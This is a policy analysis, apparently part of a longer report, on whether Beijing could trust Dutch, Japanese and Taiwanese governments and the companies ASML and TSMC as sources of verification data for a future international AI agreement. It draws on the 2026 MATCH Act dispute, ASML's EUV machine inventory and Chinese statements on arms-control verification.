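The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring. A member of parliament asked about it in April, and Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026) records that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, replied on 12 May. He said the Netherlands had raised its objections with Congress and the US administration, "particularly regarding the extraterritorial aspects" (South China Morning Post's translation). In June he travelled to Washington to repeat them to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and to lawmakers.

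The Dutch government's language became sharper in November. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The next day the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he would raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

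The lower house of parliament then wrote to Congress itself, an unusual step according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Jetten has also announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

Ministers have described a much milder response than this language suggests, with no threat of countermeasures. Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the bill passes, the government would formally ask Washington not to enforce it, Faisal reports. The government is also working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and preparing in case it passes.

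Dutch ministers and parliament have publicly opposed an ally, which is good evidence that Dutch and American interests differ. But they differ mostly over money and jurisdiction. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government favours export controls as long as it decides on licences case by case.

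Beijing could therefore expect the Dutch to resist an American demand that would cost ASML a seventh of its revenue, but not necessarily a quiet request to withhold one file, which would cost ASML nothing.

#### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 5 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April, and supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that the MATCH Act was among them and that Scott's approval was the last its sponsors needed.

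Negotiators hoped to finish before 20 December. If Trump signed the act at the end of the month, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension. An AI agreement reached after the deadline would have to rely on a Dutch licensing system that either matched the American one or had American controls on top of it.

### What the Dutch share with Washington

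Export controls on machines eventually become public, but exchanges of information between governments usually do not. In an answer to parliament about export controls, the Dutch government said that it was in constant contact with partner countries, including the United States, and regularly exchanged information with them. It would not say what it had or had not shared. It added that Dutch authorities made their own enforcement decisions, based on Dutch law, objective facts and their own risk assessment.

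A file from a Dutch ministry might therefore contain an American tip, and American officials might have seen the file before any inspectorate did. Neither would make the file false, but an inspectorate that wanted evidence that originated in the Netherlands would do better to ask for ASML's own delivery papers and service logs than for the ministry's account of them.

Relations between the intelligence services give Beijing a more serious reason for suspicion. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in January 2024 that a Dutch engineer had helped get Stuxnet, American and Israeli sabotage software, into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the newspaper, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited him, and Dutch ministers did not know the operation's purpose. The Dutch services have not confirmed the story, and some details are disputed.

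If the report is right, a Dutch service helped sabotage Natanz while the plant was under IAEA inspection, using a technician who had a normal reason to be there. A Chinese security official could easily imagine an engineer who services lithography machines being used the same way. The official would worry more about access to the chip plant than about the accuracy of the records, but that worry would make China less willing to let anyone follow up a Dutch report on site.

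In October 2025, however, the heads of the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, told the same newspaper that they had become more careful about what they shared with American services and sometimes held information back. They said they were watching for the politicisation of intelligence and for risks to human rights, but that working relations with the American agencies remained good.

#### An accusation the Dutch did not repeat

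In June 2026 the Dutch faced a situation close to one in which an inspectorate would need them. Lutnick told ASML that Washington feared one of its EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. The Dutch foreign ministry prepared answers for parliament. Its internal memo of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described the press report behind the questions as passing on rumours.

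An American cabinet member raised a suspicion about China, and the Dutch, the ally with the best records, did not support it. An ally that simply repeated American claims would have supported it. But the Dutch also had their own reasons to doubt the claim, because a missing EUV machine would have embarrassed ASML and the Dutch licensing system and helped the MATCH Act's supporters. Calling the claim a rumour is also much weaker evidence than checking every machine and reporting that none is missing.

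#### Pax Silica

In the same month as Lutnick's warning, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates policy on the supply chain for chips and AI. Sjoerdsma announced this on the visit to Washington when he lobbied against the MATCH Act. Members sign a non-binding declaration. One purpose of the group is to counter China's influence, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Commission also belong.

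Membership creates no legal duty to restrict exports or hand over data. But Beijing would count it against the Dutch as evidence of interest, since they joined voluntarily and without a 150-day deadline.

### Judging the three governments separately

The Dutch record is mixed, so China would have to judge each Dutch report on its merits. ASML's files originate in the Netherlands, and Dutch ministers have commercial reasons to avoid offending China. Dutch control is the weak point, because the government has given in to the United States several times without being legally obliged to, and it may be legally obliged to do so by mid-2027.

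Japan's position is harder to judge because it argues with the US less openly. The MATCH Act would also affect Japanese toolmakers, including Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, but the Japanese government does not seem to have campaigned against it in public, unlike the Dutch government. Japan could agree, or it could prefer to bargain in private, as both governments did in 2023.

CSIS gives some reasons to expect Japan to be reluctant. It notes that President Trump's remarks about Japan have made it harder to win support there for closer cooperation. It also argues that neither Japan nor the Netherlands can impose controls on goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with military uses. This seems inconsistent with the two countries' 2023 rules, which went beyond the Wassenaar list.

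The main problem with Japan as a source is its own quarrel with China. Relations worsened sharply in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. Even if Beijing were convinced that Washington had not influenced a Japanese report, it could still suspect Tokyo of wanting to harm China. A Japanese report would therefore be weaker evidence than a Dutch one if it accused China, but stronger if it cleared China.

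Of the three governments, Taiwan's is the least able to disagree with the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and it has supported Pax Silica without signing the declaration. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not Taiwan. The MATCH Act matters less to Taiwan because Taiwan is important for making chips rather than the machines that print them.

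Taiwan's most valuable records would concern American customers, and its government's interests are a serious problem here. If a Taiwanese official found that TSMC had made more chips for an American company than the United States had declared, reporting it would expose the country that protects Taiwan. The official would be much more tempted to say nothing than a Dutch official would be.

Beijing also claims Taiwan as part of China and does not recognise its government. It could hardly treat a certificate from Taiwan's economics ministry as a report by a foreign state, however accurate the figures were. TSMC would have to give its records directly to an inspectorate, and Beijing's judgement would then depend mainly on how far it trusted the company.

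## What ASML and TSMC have done with their records

An inspectorate that did not want to rely on governments could ask the companies directly for their records. ASML and TSMC have never filed anything with such a body, but both have had to decide what to tell Washington about China. The closest test was in 2026, when ASML used its own records to respond to an American suspicion that one of its EUV machines was in China.

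### ASML's count of its EUV machines

Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised the suspicion with ASML's senior leaders in April 2026. The company responded by circulating a document headed "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington. TechSpot reported that ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, with none in China. These 340 machines are all the EUV machines that ASML has produced, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* The machine that SMIC ordered before its export licence expired in 2019 is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

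ASML's confidence rests largely on its connection to the machines. An EUV machine in use communicates continuously with the company, which can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity". Disconnecting a machine to move it would trigger an alert. ASML also told American officials that customers cannot move a machine without the company's help. Each machine weighs 180 tonnes, has about 100,000 components and takes several aircraft to transport. A stolen machine would also be hard to keep running, because EUV machines need constant maintenance by ASML's engineers.

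These arguments are stronger for some machines than for others. An alert shows only that a machine has stopped communicating, and somebody has to find out why. The 26 decommissioned machines are presumably offline, so ASML must rely on its records of where each one went. Because the inventory counts whole machines, a missing mirror or light source would not change the total.

*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reported on 19 June that ASML separately denied ever sending China any parts or equipment designed specifically for EUV machines. The denial covers ASML's own shipments, so it could be true even if a supplier or former customer had sent parts to China.

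### What Washington claimed and withheld

The American claim narrowed as more officials described it. Lutnick had worried about a whole machine. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had shipped Chinese customers certain EUV components and special equipment for transporting EUV machines. They did not say they had proof of a machine operating in China.

They also refused to show any documents, because the information was sensitive. ASML repeatedly asked for the evidence but had received none by early July, The Economist reported. People briefed on the claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". The United States had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

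American officials would not explain why they had taken no public enforcement action if they suspected so serious a breach. They may have been protecting a source inside a Chinese plant, or they may have had little evidence, and outsiders can't tell which. Still, their refusal to explain counts somewhat against the claim about a whole machine, as does their retreat to a claim about components.

The officials also said ASML was not acting in good faith, and TechSpot reports that they cited its rush to ship DUV machines before the 2023 restrictions took effect. So they judged the inventory ASML had drawn up partly by the company's past conduct, much as a Chinese official might judge a Dutch file.

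The dispute has not been settled in public, but American pressure has continued. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites an August report by the Dutch news site NU.nl that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands to ban nearly all sales of ASML's equipment to China.

The episode offers Beijing some evidence that Washington does not fully control ASML. While Congress was considering the MATCH Act, ASML contradicted a US cabinet member in writing on a question about China. ASML was also defending itself, so the document was not purely against its interest. But a supplier under Washington's full control would hardly have circulated such a document among US officials.

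The document did not, however, persuade the senior officials who spoke to Bloomberg. If the United States proposed to use ASML's files as evidence against China, Chinese negotiators could ask why the company's files had not been good enough to clear China in 2026.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of ASML's inventory. Sterling's *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* notes that the company does not disclose information about its customers. The Dutch government doesn't either. In an answer recorded by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), it refused to say how many ASML machines were in Russia, on the grounds that a company's past exports are confidential.

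The Dutch government was just as reserved about the EUV claim. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities had no reason at present to take enforcement action. The trade minister would not give an opinion on ASML's denial, though he agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls. Eight days earlier he had told The Economist that the government was not investigating.

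Customs data can also show that a shipment crossed the border, but often not whether the parts in it were for an old machine or a new one. In December 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS and its current affairs programme Nieuwsuur reported, based at least partly on Chinese import and export data, that ASML had supplied parts to Chinese customers including a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned defence conglomerate. In *ASML deserved better*, the China specialist van der Lugt (2025) objected that the programme had not established which parts ASML had delivered or for which machines.

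Industry experts could judge only what was plausible. Many of those The Economist consulted thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed that components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. An intelligence service might also have mistaken equipment from China's own EUV project for ASML's. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers built the project's prototype and were testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

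Bloomberg remarked that ASML had been left to prove a negative. An inspectorate could prove that none of the machines are in China, because there are few of them and only ASML makes them. If inspectors knew that ASML had built only 340 machines and found 340 outside China, none could be in China. They could check the total against the records of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025) describes Zeiss as the only firm able to make them smooth enough, so its deliveries limit how many machines ASML could have built. Spare mirrors would make this check less exact, and the two companies' records are not fully independent because ASML owns a minority stake in the Zeiss business concerned.

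Beijing can find out more easily than any of these outsiders whether a bus-sized EUV machine is running in one of its own chip plants. If there is none, Chinese officials know that ASML's inventory was right on this point and that Lutnick's suspicion was wrong. That should raise their opinion of ASML's records, but only a little, because EUV machines are the easiest of its products to track. An inspectorate would care more about the hundreds of DUV machines already in China, which the 2026 inventory did not cover.

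### The "eyes and ears" allegation

Seven months before the EUV dispute became public, a Dutch book alleged that ASML had offered to have its engineers gather information on Chinese customers for the United States. The book was by Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, who had reported on ASML for Bloomberg News. The allegation would give Beijing reason to distrust ASML altogether.

3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* summarises a report in NL Times, an English-language Dutch news site. After the January 2023 deal, the Dutch and American governments had an informal understanding that ASML would deliver only a limited number of DUV machines to China before the restrictions took full effect. According to the book, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, sold more than that. Rutte told him that the company "was venturing into dangerous territory" and that Washington wanted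 it to regain American trust.

Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines in China. Wennink allegedly proposed instead that ASML keep servicing them and have its engineers report on what Chinese customers were doing. The phrase "Washington's eyes and ears in China" comes from a senior US official quoted in the book.

ASML denies all of this. Its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading", and denies that the company knowingly broke any agreement with the Dutch or American governments. Before publication, ASML had told the authors in writing that statements in the book were highly inaccurate and reserved the right to take further action.

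The sources for the allegation are anonymous. Baazil and Koc write that they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, nearly all on condition of anonymity. They say every important revelation rests on several sources and never on only one side's account. ASML did not cooperate with the book, though Baazil and Koc spoke to people from the company independently. Two consecutive chapters, about a broken gentlemen's agreement and "an extraordinary proposal", follow the same outline as the press account.

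Readers can't test those assurances, and some of the sources may have wanted to damage ASML. Van der Lugt writes that Koc once told her, with another China expert present, that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information for certain ASML stories. She does not say this story was one of them. But an American official who wanted ASML out of China would have had a reason to tell it, because it could turn Chinese customers against the company.

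ASML's denial is weak evidence too. The company could have lost its Chinese business by admitting such an offer, so it would have denied the story even if it were true. The allegation therefore remains unproven. Even if it is accurate, it describes only an offer and is not evidence that engineers ever reported anything.

Even if unproven, the allegation would add to the suspicion that the Natanz story raises about foreign engineers with access to sensitive plants. ASML's engineers often work alongside Chinese engineers and see much more than an inspectorate would need to know.

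The connection behind ASML's inventory raises a similar problem. ASML employees told Dutch officials that an EUV machine could be stopped remotely if China invaded Taiwan, according to Baazil and Koc, and a Taiwanese minister later confirmed it. If an AI agreement put similar monitoring on machines in China, Beijing would want to know whether the link could also switch them off.

### TSMC's two disclosures

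TSMC made its two best-known disclosures to the US government. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to companies throughout the chip supply chain. The department asked chipmakers about their inventories, their unfilled orders, and each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might compel companies to answer if they did not cooperate.

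TSMC replied before the November deadline. It said it had given no information about specific customers, but outsiders could not confirm this because TSMC filed part of its answer confidentially. If TSMC's account is right, it withheld how many advanced chips each American company had bought, which is the detail most needed for checking American compliance.

The second disclosure concerned a possible breach of US law. Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, had found a TSMC chip in one of Huawei's AI processors. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

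TSMC's notice is fairly strong evidence that its chips had reached Huawei, because the company risked a heavy penalty by reporting this. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the fine might be $1 billion or more. TSMC risked less by coming forward than it seems, though, because TechInsights already had the chip and was likely to publish its findings.

The case also exposed a weakness in production records. TSMC knew which company had ordered the chips, but not where they would end up. An inspectorate reading TSMC's files in early 2024 would have seen a large order from Sophgo and no sign of Huawei. The files were accurate, but only a physical examination of Huawei's product revealed where the chips had gone. CSIS later estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million chips through such orders.

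The same thing could happen with American customers. If a US company bought chips through an intermediary, TSMC's records might list the orders accurately but still mislead China about who was using the chips.

### What makes companies talk or keep quiet

US export rules give both companies a reason beyond goodwill to share information with Washington. The rules reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own possible violation, and since 2023 a deliberate decision not to report a significant one has been grounds for a harsher penalty. TSMC therefore had a legal reason to go to the Commerce Department in 2024. No comparable rule would require it to tell Beijing if an American company had bought more chips than the US government had declared, so an AI agreement would have to create that duty.

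ASML's main legal duty is to the Dutch government, which decides on its export licences. In its reply to Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) argued that suppliers cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face restrictions, and that national security is a matter for governments. An inspectorate could divide the work the same way, with ASML supplying delivery dates and serial numbers and others deciding whether they indicate a violation.

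In November 2024 the China committee of the US House of Representatives asked five technology companies, including ASML, for information about their exports to China (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). ASML also depends on American parts. According to Baazil and Koc, when Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials warned that a wrong decision on the Chinese EUV order would make ASML lose its supply of lasers from San Diego and stop EUV production.

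The Economist reported that Beijing has introduced regulations that allow it to penalise foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls. A company that gave Washington its file on a Chinese customer might therefore avoid trouble in the United States but face it in China.

ASML also has a commercial reason to protect its Chinese customers. China was its largest market in 2024, accounting for 36 per cent of sales, or about €10 billion. If a Chinese chipmaker learned that ASML had exposed it, it could buy from Nikon or a Chinese toolmaker where they offered a substitute, and other Chinese customers might follow. As with Dutch officials who fear Chinese retaliation, this makes ASML's accusations against Chinese customers more believable, but it also makes ASML's silence weaker evidence that those customers have done nothing wrong.

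The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China* argues that ASML would not have risked the export licence its business depends on to supply one Chinese customer illegally. That is a good reason to doubt that ASML's management approved the sale of an EUV machine. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a supplier or an employee sold parts, because they would not be risking their own licence.

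These motives are changing as ASML depends less on China. China's share of its system sales fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine, and ASML has agreed to help build Elon Musk's $55 billion chip plant in Texas. ASML would therefore have less reason to shield customers in China, and Beijing would have less commercial influence over what it reported.

TSMC earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from North American customers in 2024 and about 11 per cent from Chinese customers. The records China would most want are therefore the ones TSMC has the strongest commercial reason to keep private.

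## What Chinese officials and scholars say

No Chinese official seems to have said publicly whether Beijing would accept ASML's or TSMC's records as evidence under an AI agreement. But officials have said a good deal about the places where those companies are based, verification in other treaties, and foreign hardware that might send information from inside China. A few Chinese scholars have begun writing about how to verify AI agreements.

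These statements differ in authority. A white paper from the State Council, China's cabinet, sets out government policy, and a ministry's statement commits at least that ministry. State media rank lower, although *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has far more authority than Global Times, a nationalist tabloid with an English edition for foreign readers. Scholars speak for themselves, but those quoted in Global Times rarely differ much from the official position.

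Each speaker also has an audience in mind. A commerce minister who wants Chinese plants to keep buying Dutch machines will call the Netherlands a partner whatever he thinks of it. Most of these statements are therefore cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them even if they are untrue. China's conduct under other treaties is better evidence of whether it would trust the data.

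### The Netherlands as a partner under pressure

China's commerce ministry criticized Japan's export controls more harshly than the Dutch ones. When Japan issued its regulations in May 2023, the ministry called them an abuse of export controls, told Tokyo to correct its mistake at once and reserved the right to respond. When the Dutch published their order five weeks later, the ministry said it was "dissatisfied", a word it repeated in September 2024. It blamed Washington for coercing its allies and noted that Chinese and Dutch officials had been discussing the controls for months. Both countries had restricted similar equipment after the same deal in Washington, so the difference in tone probably reflects politics more than the rules.

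The milder wording gave the Dutch room to change course. It also implies that a government that restricts exports because Washington coerces it might withhold records or pass them on for the same reason. In the ministry's account, the Dutch lack independence more because Washington controls them than because they share its interests.

The ministry kept to this line in 2026. In April it warned that the MATCH Act would seriously disrupt the international trading order and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In July the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met Sjoerdsma in Beijing during the dispute over the supposedly missing EUV machine. Wang asked for stable chip supplies, fair treatment of Chinese investors and a proper settlement of corporate disputes (Chen 2026, *MOFCOM urges the Netherlands to stabilize semiconductor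 supply chains*).

Chinese officials used their friendliest language in late November, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the two countries "important cooperation partners" (Global Times, *China expects Dutch FM's visit to boost mutual trust, cooperation*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the Netherlands as a "gateway" for cooperation with Europe (Zhang, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*, 2026).

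The two ministers also issued a joint text on 25 November, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026). They reaffirmed their governments' regular talks on export controls, whose ninth round had taken place in Shenzhen on 5 November. They agreed to start bilateral consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, and welcomed further exchange on AI development and safety. The Chinese version, published by Xinhua as *中荷外长共识声明* (2026), contains the same commitments.

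Both governments had to accept every sentence of the declaration, so it is better evidence than what either tells its own public about a meeting. It does not mention verification or company records. But it gives China and the Netherlands three places to discuss supplier data without American officials present: the export control talks, the new arms control consultations and the exchanges on AI.

Earlier in November, the Dutch cybersecurity authorities published a report alleging Chinese cyberattacks, and the Chinese embassy declared its "firm opposition", according to Global Times. The denial is weak evidence about whether the report was right, but it suggests how Beijing would first respond to a Dutch file about a secret chip plant. Still, the quarrel did not stop the two ministers from issuing their declaration less than three weeks later.

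Chinese scholars describe the Dutch much as the ministries do. Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University told Global Times that relations had suffered because the Netherlands sided with Washington on some issues, and that the government that took office in February wanted to repair them. Chinese coverage also highlighted signs of Dutch defiance. Ma cited a Reuters report that the Dutch government would consider countermeasures with the EU if the MATCH Act became law.

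The comment closest to the subject of supplier data came from Zhou Mi, who works at the commerce ministry's think tank, the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation. Zhou objected that Washington was demanding that its allies "provide information and regulatory support" and rewrite their own rules.

Zhou was objecting to an American demand, and did not suggest that Dutch records were false or that no outsider should see them. Zhou's complaint about sovereignty would not apply if an inspectorate with Chinese members asked for the same records under a treaty that the Dutch had chosen to join. But the remark shows how easily Beijing could claim that Washington had forced an ally to hand over records Beijing disliked. An inspectorate could answer that charge better if the treaty required the records and ASML had sent them before anyone accused China.

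### Japan's missing information and Taiwan's missing status

Beijing uses much harsher language about Japan. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office's white paper of 27 November, has a long passage on the chemical weapons that Japanese troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. The government says that these weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people and that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them. It also complains that Japan has still not given "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" on where the weapons are.

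China complains that Japan has left out information, not that it has invented any. It wants Japan to collect and share what it knows promptly, and to work with China on searching for the weapons and confirming leads. It also wants stricter supervision and verification by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the treaty that bans them. In this case, at least, Beijing has responded to its distrust of Japan by asking for more Japanese records, under joint and international checks.

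The comparison is limited because Japan is the accused in the weapons dispute and China is the victim, so China gains from every record that Japan hands over. Under an AI agreement, China might be the accused. The white paper also appeared during the crisis over Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, which gave Beijing another reason to dwell on Japan's wartime record, though it has complained about the weapons for decades.

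Elsewhere in the paper, the government accuses "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains in the name of non-proliferation. It probably had the Dutch and Japanese export controls partly in mind, but it names neither country there.

The obstacle with Taiwan is its status rather than the accuracy of its data, because Beijing does not recognise its government. In the November declaration, the Netherlands "reaffirms its commitment to its One China Policy". The Chinese text has no equivalent of "its", but it uses the word "policy" (政策) instead of Beijing's "one-China principle" (原则), under which Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Chinese diplomats negotiate over single words on this subject, so they would be unlikely to let a treaty list Taiwan's economics ministry beside the Dutch and Japanese ones.

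Beijing might accept an arrangement that avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its nuclear facilities for decades and refers to it as "Taiwan, China". Beijing tolerates the inspections because the agency does not treat Taiwan's government as that of a state. An AI inspectorate could collect TSMC's records on similar terms.

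### What Beijing wants from verification

China's statements on nuclear verification are a reasonable guide to what it would say about AI, because the same officials deal with both. The foreign ministry's arms control department, which covers nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

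In 2025 the UN asked governments for their views on creating a group of technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification. In its reply, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), China accepted that effective verification makes compliance more credible. It was willing to support an expert group under the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, if the group had a clear mandate, was objective and worked by consensus. China also wanted the group to start with the easier tasks.

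A clear mandate would suit supplier data quite well, because selective reporting is harder when a treaty lists the records suppliers must file. But China might argue that inspectors had no right to use information not on the list, such as a tip from an ASML engineer.

Consensus would cause more trouble, because it gives every member a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. In the 2025 reply, the ministry discussed how experts should work and did not address how an inspectorate should reach findings against a state. But in the white paper, the Chinese government also says that IAEA member states should decide by consensus how to apply safeguards to Australia's planned nuclear submarines. If an AI inspectorate needed consensus for its findings, China could block any finding based on ASML's files, and the United States could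 block any based on TSMC's. The inspectorate could still give members the evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. A finding that no member blocked would be unusually persuasive, and Thompson makes a similar argument about the Security Council's approval.

The ministry also insisted that verification "must be coupled to specific nuclear disarmament treaties" and opposed any universal template. For AI, this would mean agreeing on limits first and then on how to check them. Beijing could therefore object if Western governments asked suppliers to start filing records now so that a working system would exist when an agreement was reached. Beijing would also have a practical reason to object, because the records needed depend on whether the agreement limits chips, chip plants or training runs.

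China's interests help explain these positions. Its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American or Russian one, and in its reply the ministry said that the countries with the largest arsenals bear "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament. Because American companies have far more advanced chips, China could make the same argument about AI and ask to see TSMC's records on those chips before ASML opened its files on China.

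One passage in the white paper is harder to reconcile with supplier data. On nuclear weapons, the Chinese government says that each state should decide voluntarily how transparent to be, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. ASML's records would reveal capabilities, whether or not China volunteered them. A treaty could make the reporting formally voluntary, because China would consent to it by signing, but the records would still show capabilities rather than intentions and policies.

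Yet China has accepted intrusive checks in other fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 chemical weapons inspections by the OPCW, which the government says is more than any other country, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. It also hosts monitoring stations certified for the nuclear test ban treaty, the latest of which was certified at Kunming in August 2025. Accepting these checks is stronger evidence that China is willing to be verified than any general endorsement of verification, because inspections take time and can expose secrets. But China had declared those industrial sites itself, and an advanced chip plant is more sensitive than most chemical plants.

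China's support for verification that does not yet exist is less informative. In the white paper, China calls for a verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons and a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States withdrew from the last serious negotiations on such a protocol in 2001, so China can endorse one without much risk of having to open its laboratories to inspectors.

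The government says it supports a "comprehensive, objective and impartial investigation" of alleged uses of chemical weapons, and opposes attempts to bypass the chemical weapons treaty's own procedures. It would object in the same way if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States jointly announced an accusation outside an AI treaty's procedures. The white paper's chapter on AI covers only military uses. In it, the government calls for human control of weapons and a broadly accepted system of international rules, but proposes no way to check compliance.

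### Nvidia's summons over the H20 chip

The best evidence of how Beijing reacts to foreign monitoring of hardware is its treatment of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia had made a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. It said the chips had serious security problems, and told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

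The regulator gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for exported AI chips to carry location tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither showed that the H20 contained such technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

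Lutnick treated ASML in much the same way the following year. In both cases, officials made a serious allegation about hardware without publishing their evidence, and left a company to prove a negative. Beijing at least let Nvidia respond, but it alone would decide whether the response was good enough.

The regulator may have had other motives. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about the H20 helped with that. It also gave Chinese negotiators something to raise in trade talks with Washington. So Chinese officials may not have believed the H20 was spying on its owners, but the summons shows that they could use an American proposal to track chips as a reason to distrust chips already sold.

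The fear also fits what China had said before. Its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security asked technology companies not to install backdoors in their products. The government praises the initiative in the white paper, where it also says that each state has jurisdiction over the information systems and data on its territory.

The lesson for supplier data depends on where the record is made. An invoice issued at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven contains no information about what happens inside a Chinese plant after delivery. A machine that sends operating data from Shanghai to the Netherlands is much closer to what the regulator said it feared. Engineers' service reports fall somewhere between the two, because a Chinese customer has to let the engineer in and can watch him work. An agreement that began with delivery records and left out live connections would therefore give Beijing less to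 object to.

### Chinese writing on AI agreements

After President Trump's visit in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, ending a two-year gap in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Each government would report on itself, so the system would need no data from suppliers.

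Xi Jinping and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, *Qiushi* had published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is strong language for such an authoritative journal, and it suggests that the Party allows serious discussion of the danger an AI agreement would address. But *Qiushi* did not call for AI development to slow down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

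Chinese scholars go further, mostly in meetings with American experts. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (June 2026) is a set of essays by Tsinghua researchers that draws on those talks. In it, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency soon, and that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust make talks even harder. Sun would start with less sensitive subjects, such as shared ways of assessing AI risks. Supplier data would be hard to fit into that plan because they are commercial records about factories that both governments regard as strategic.

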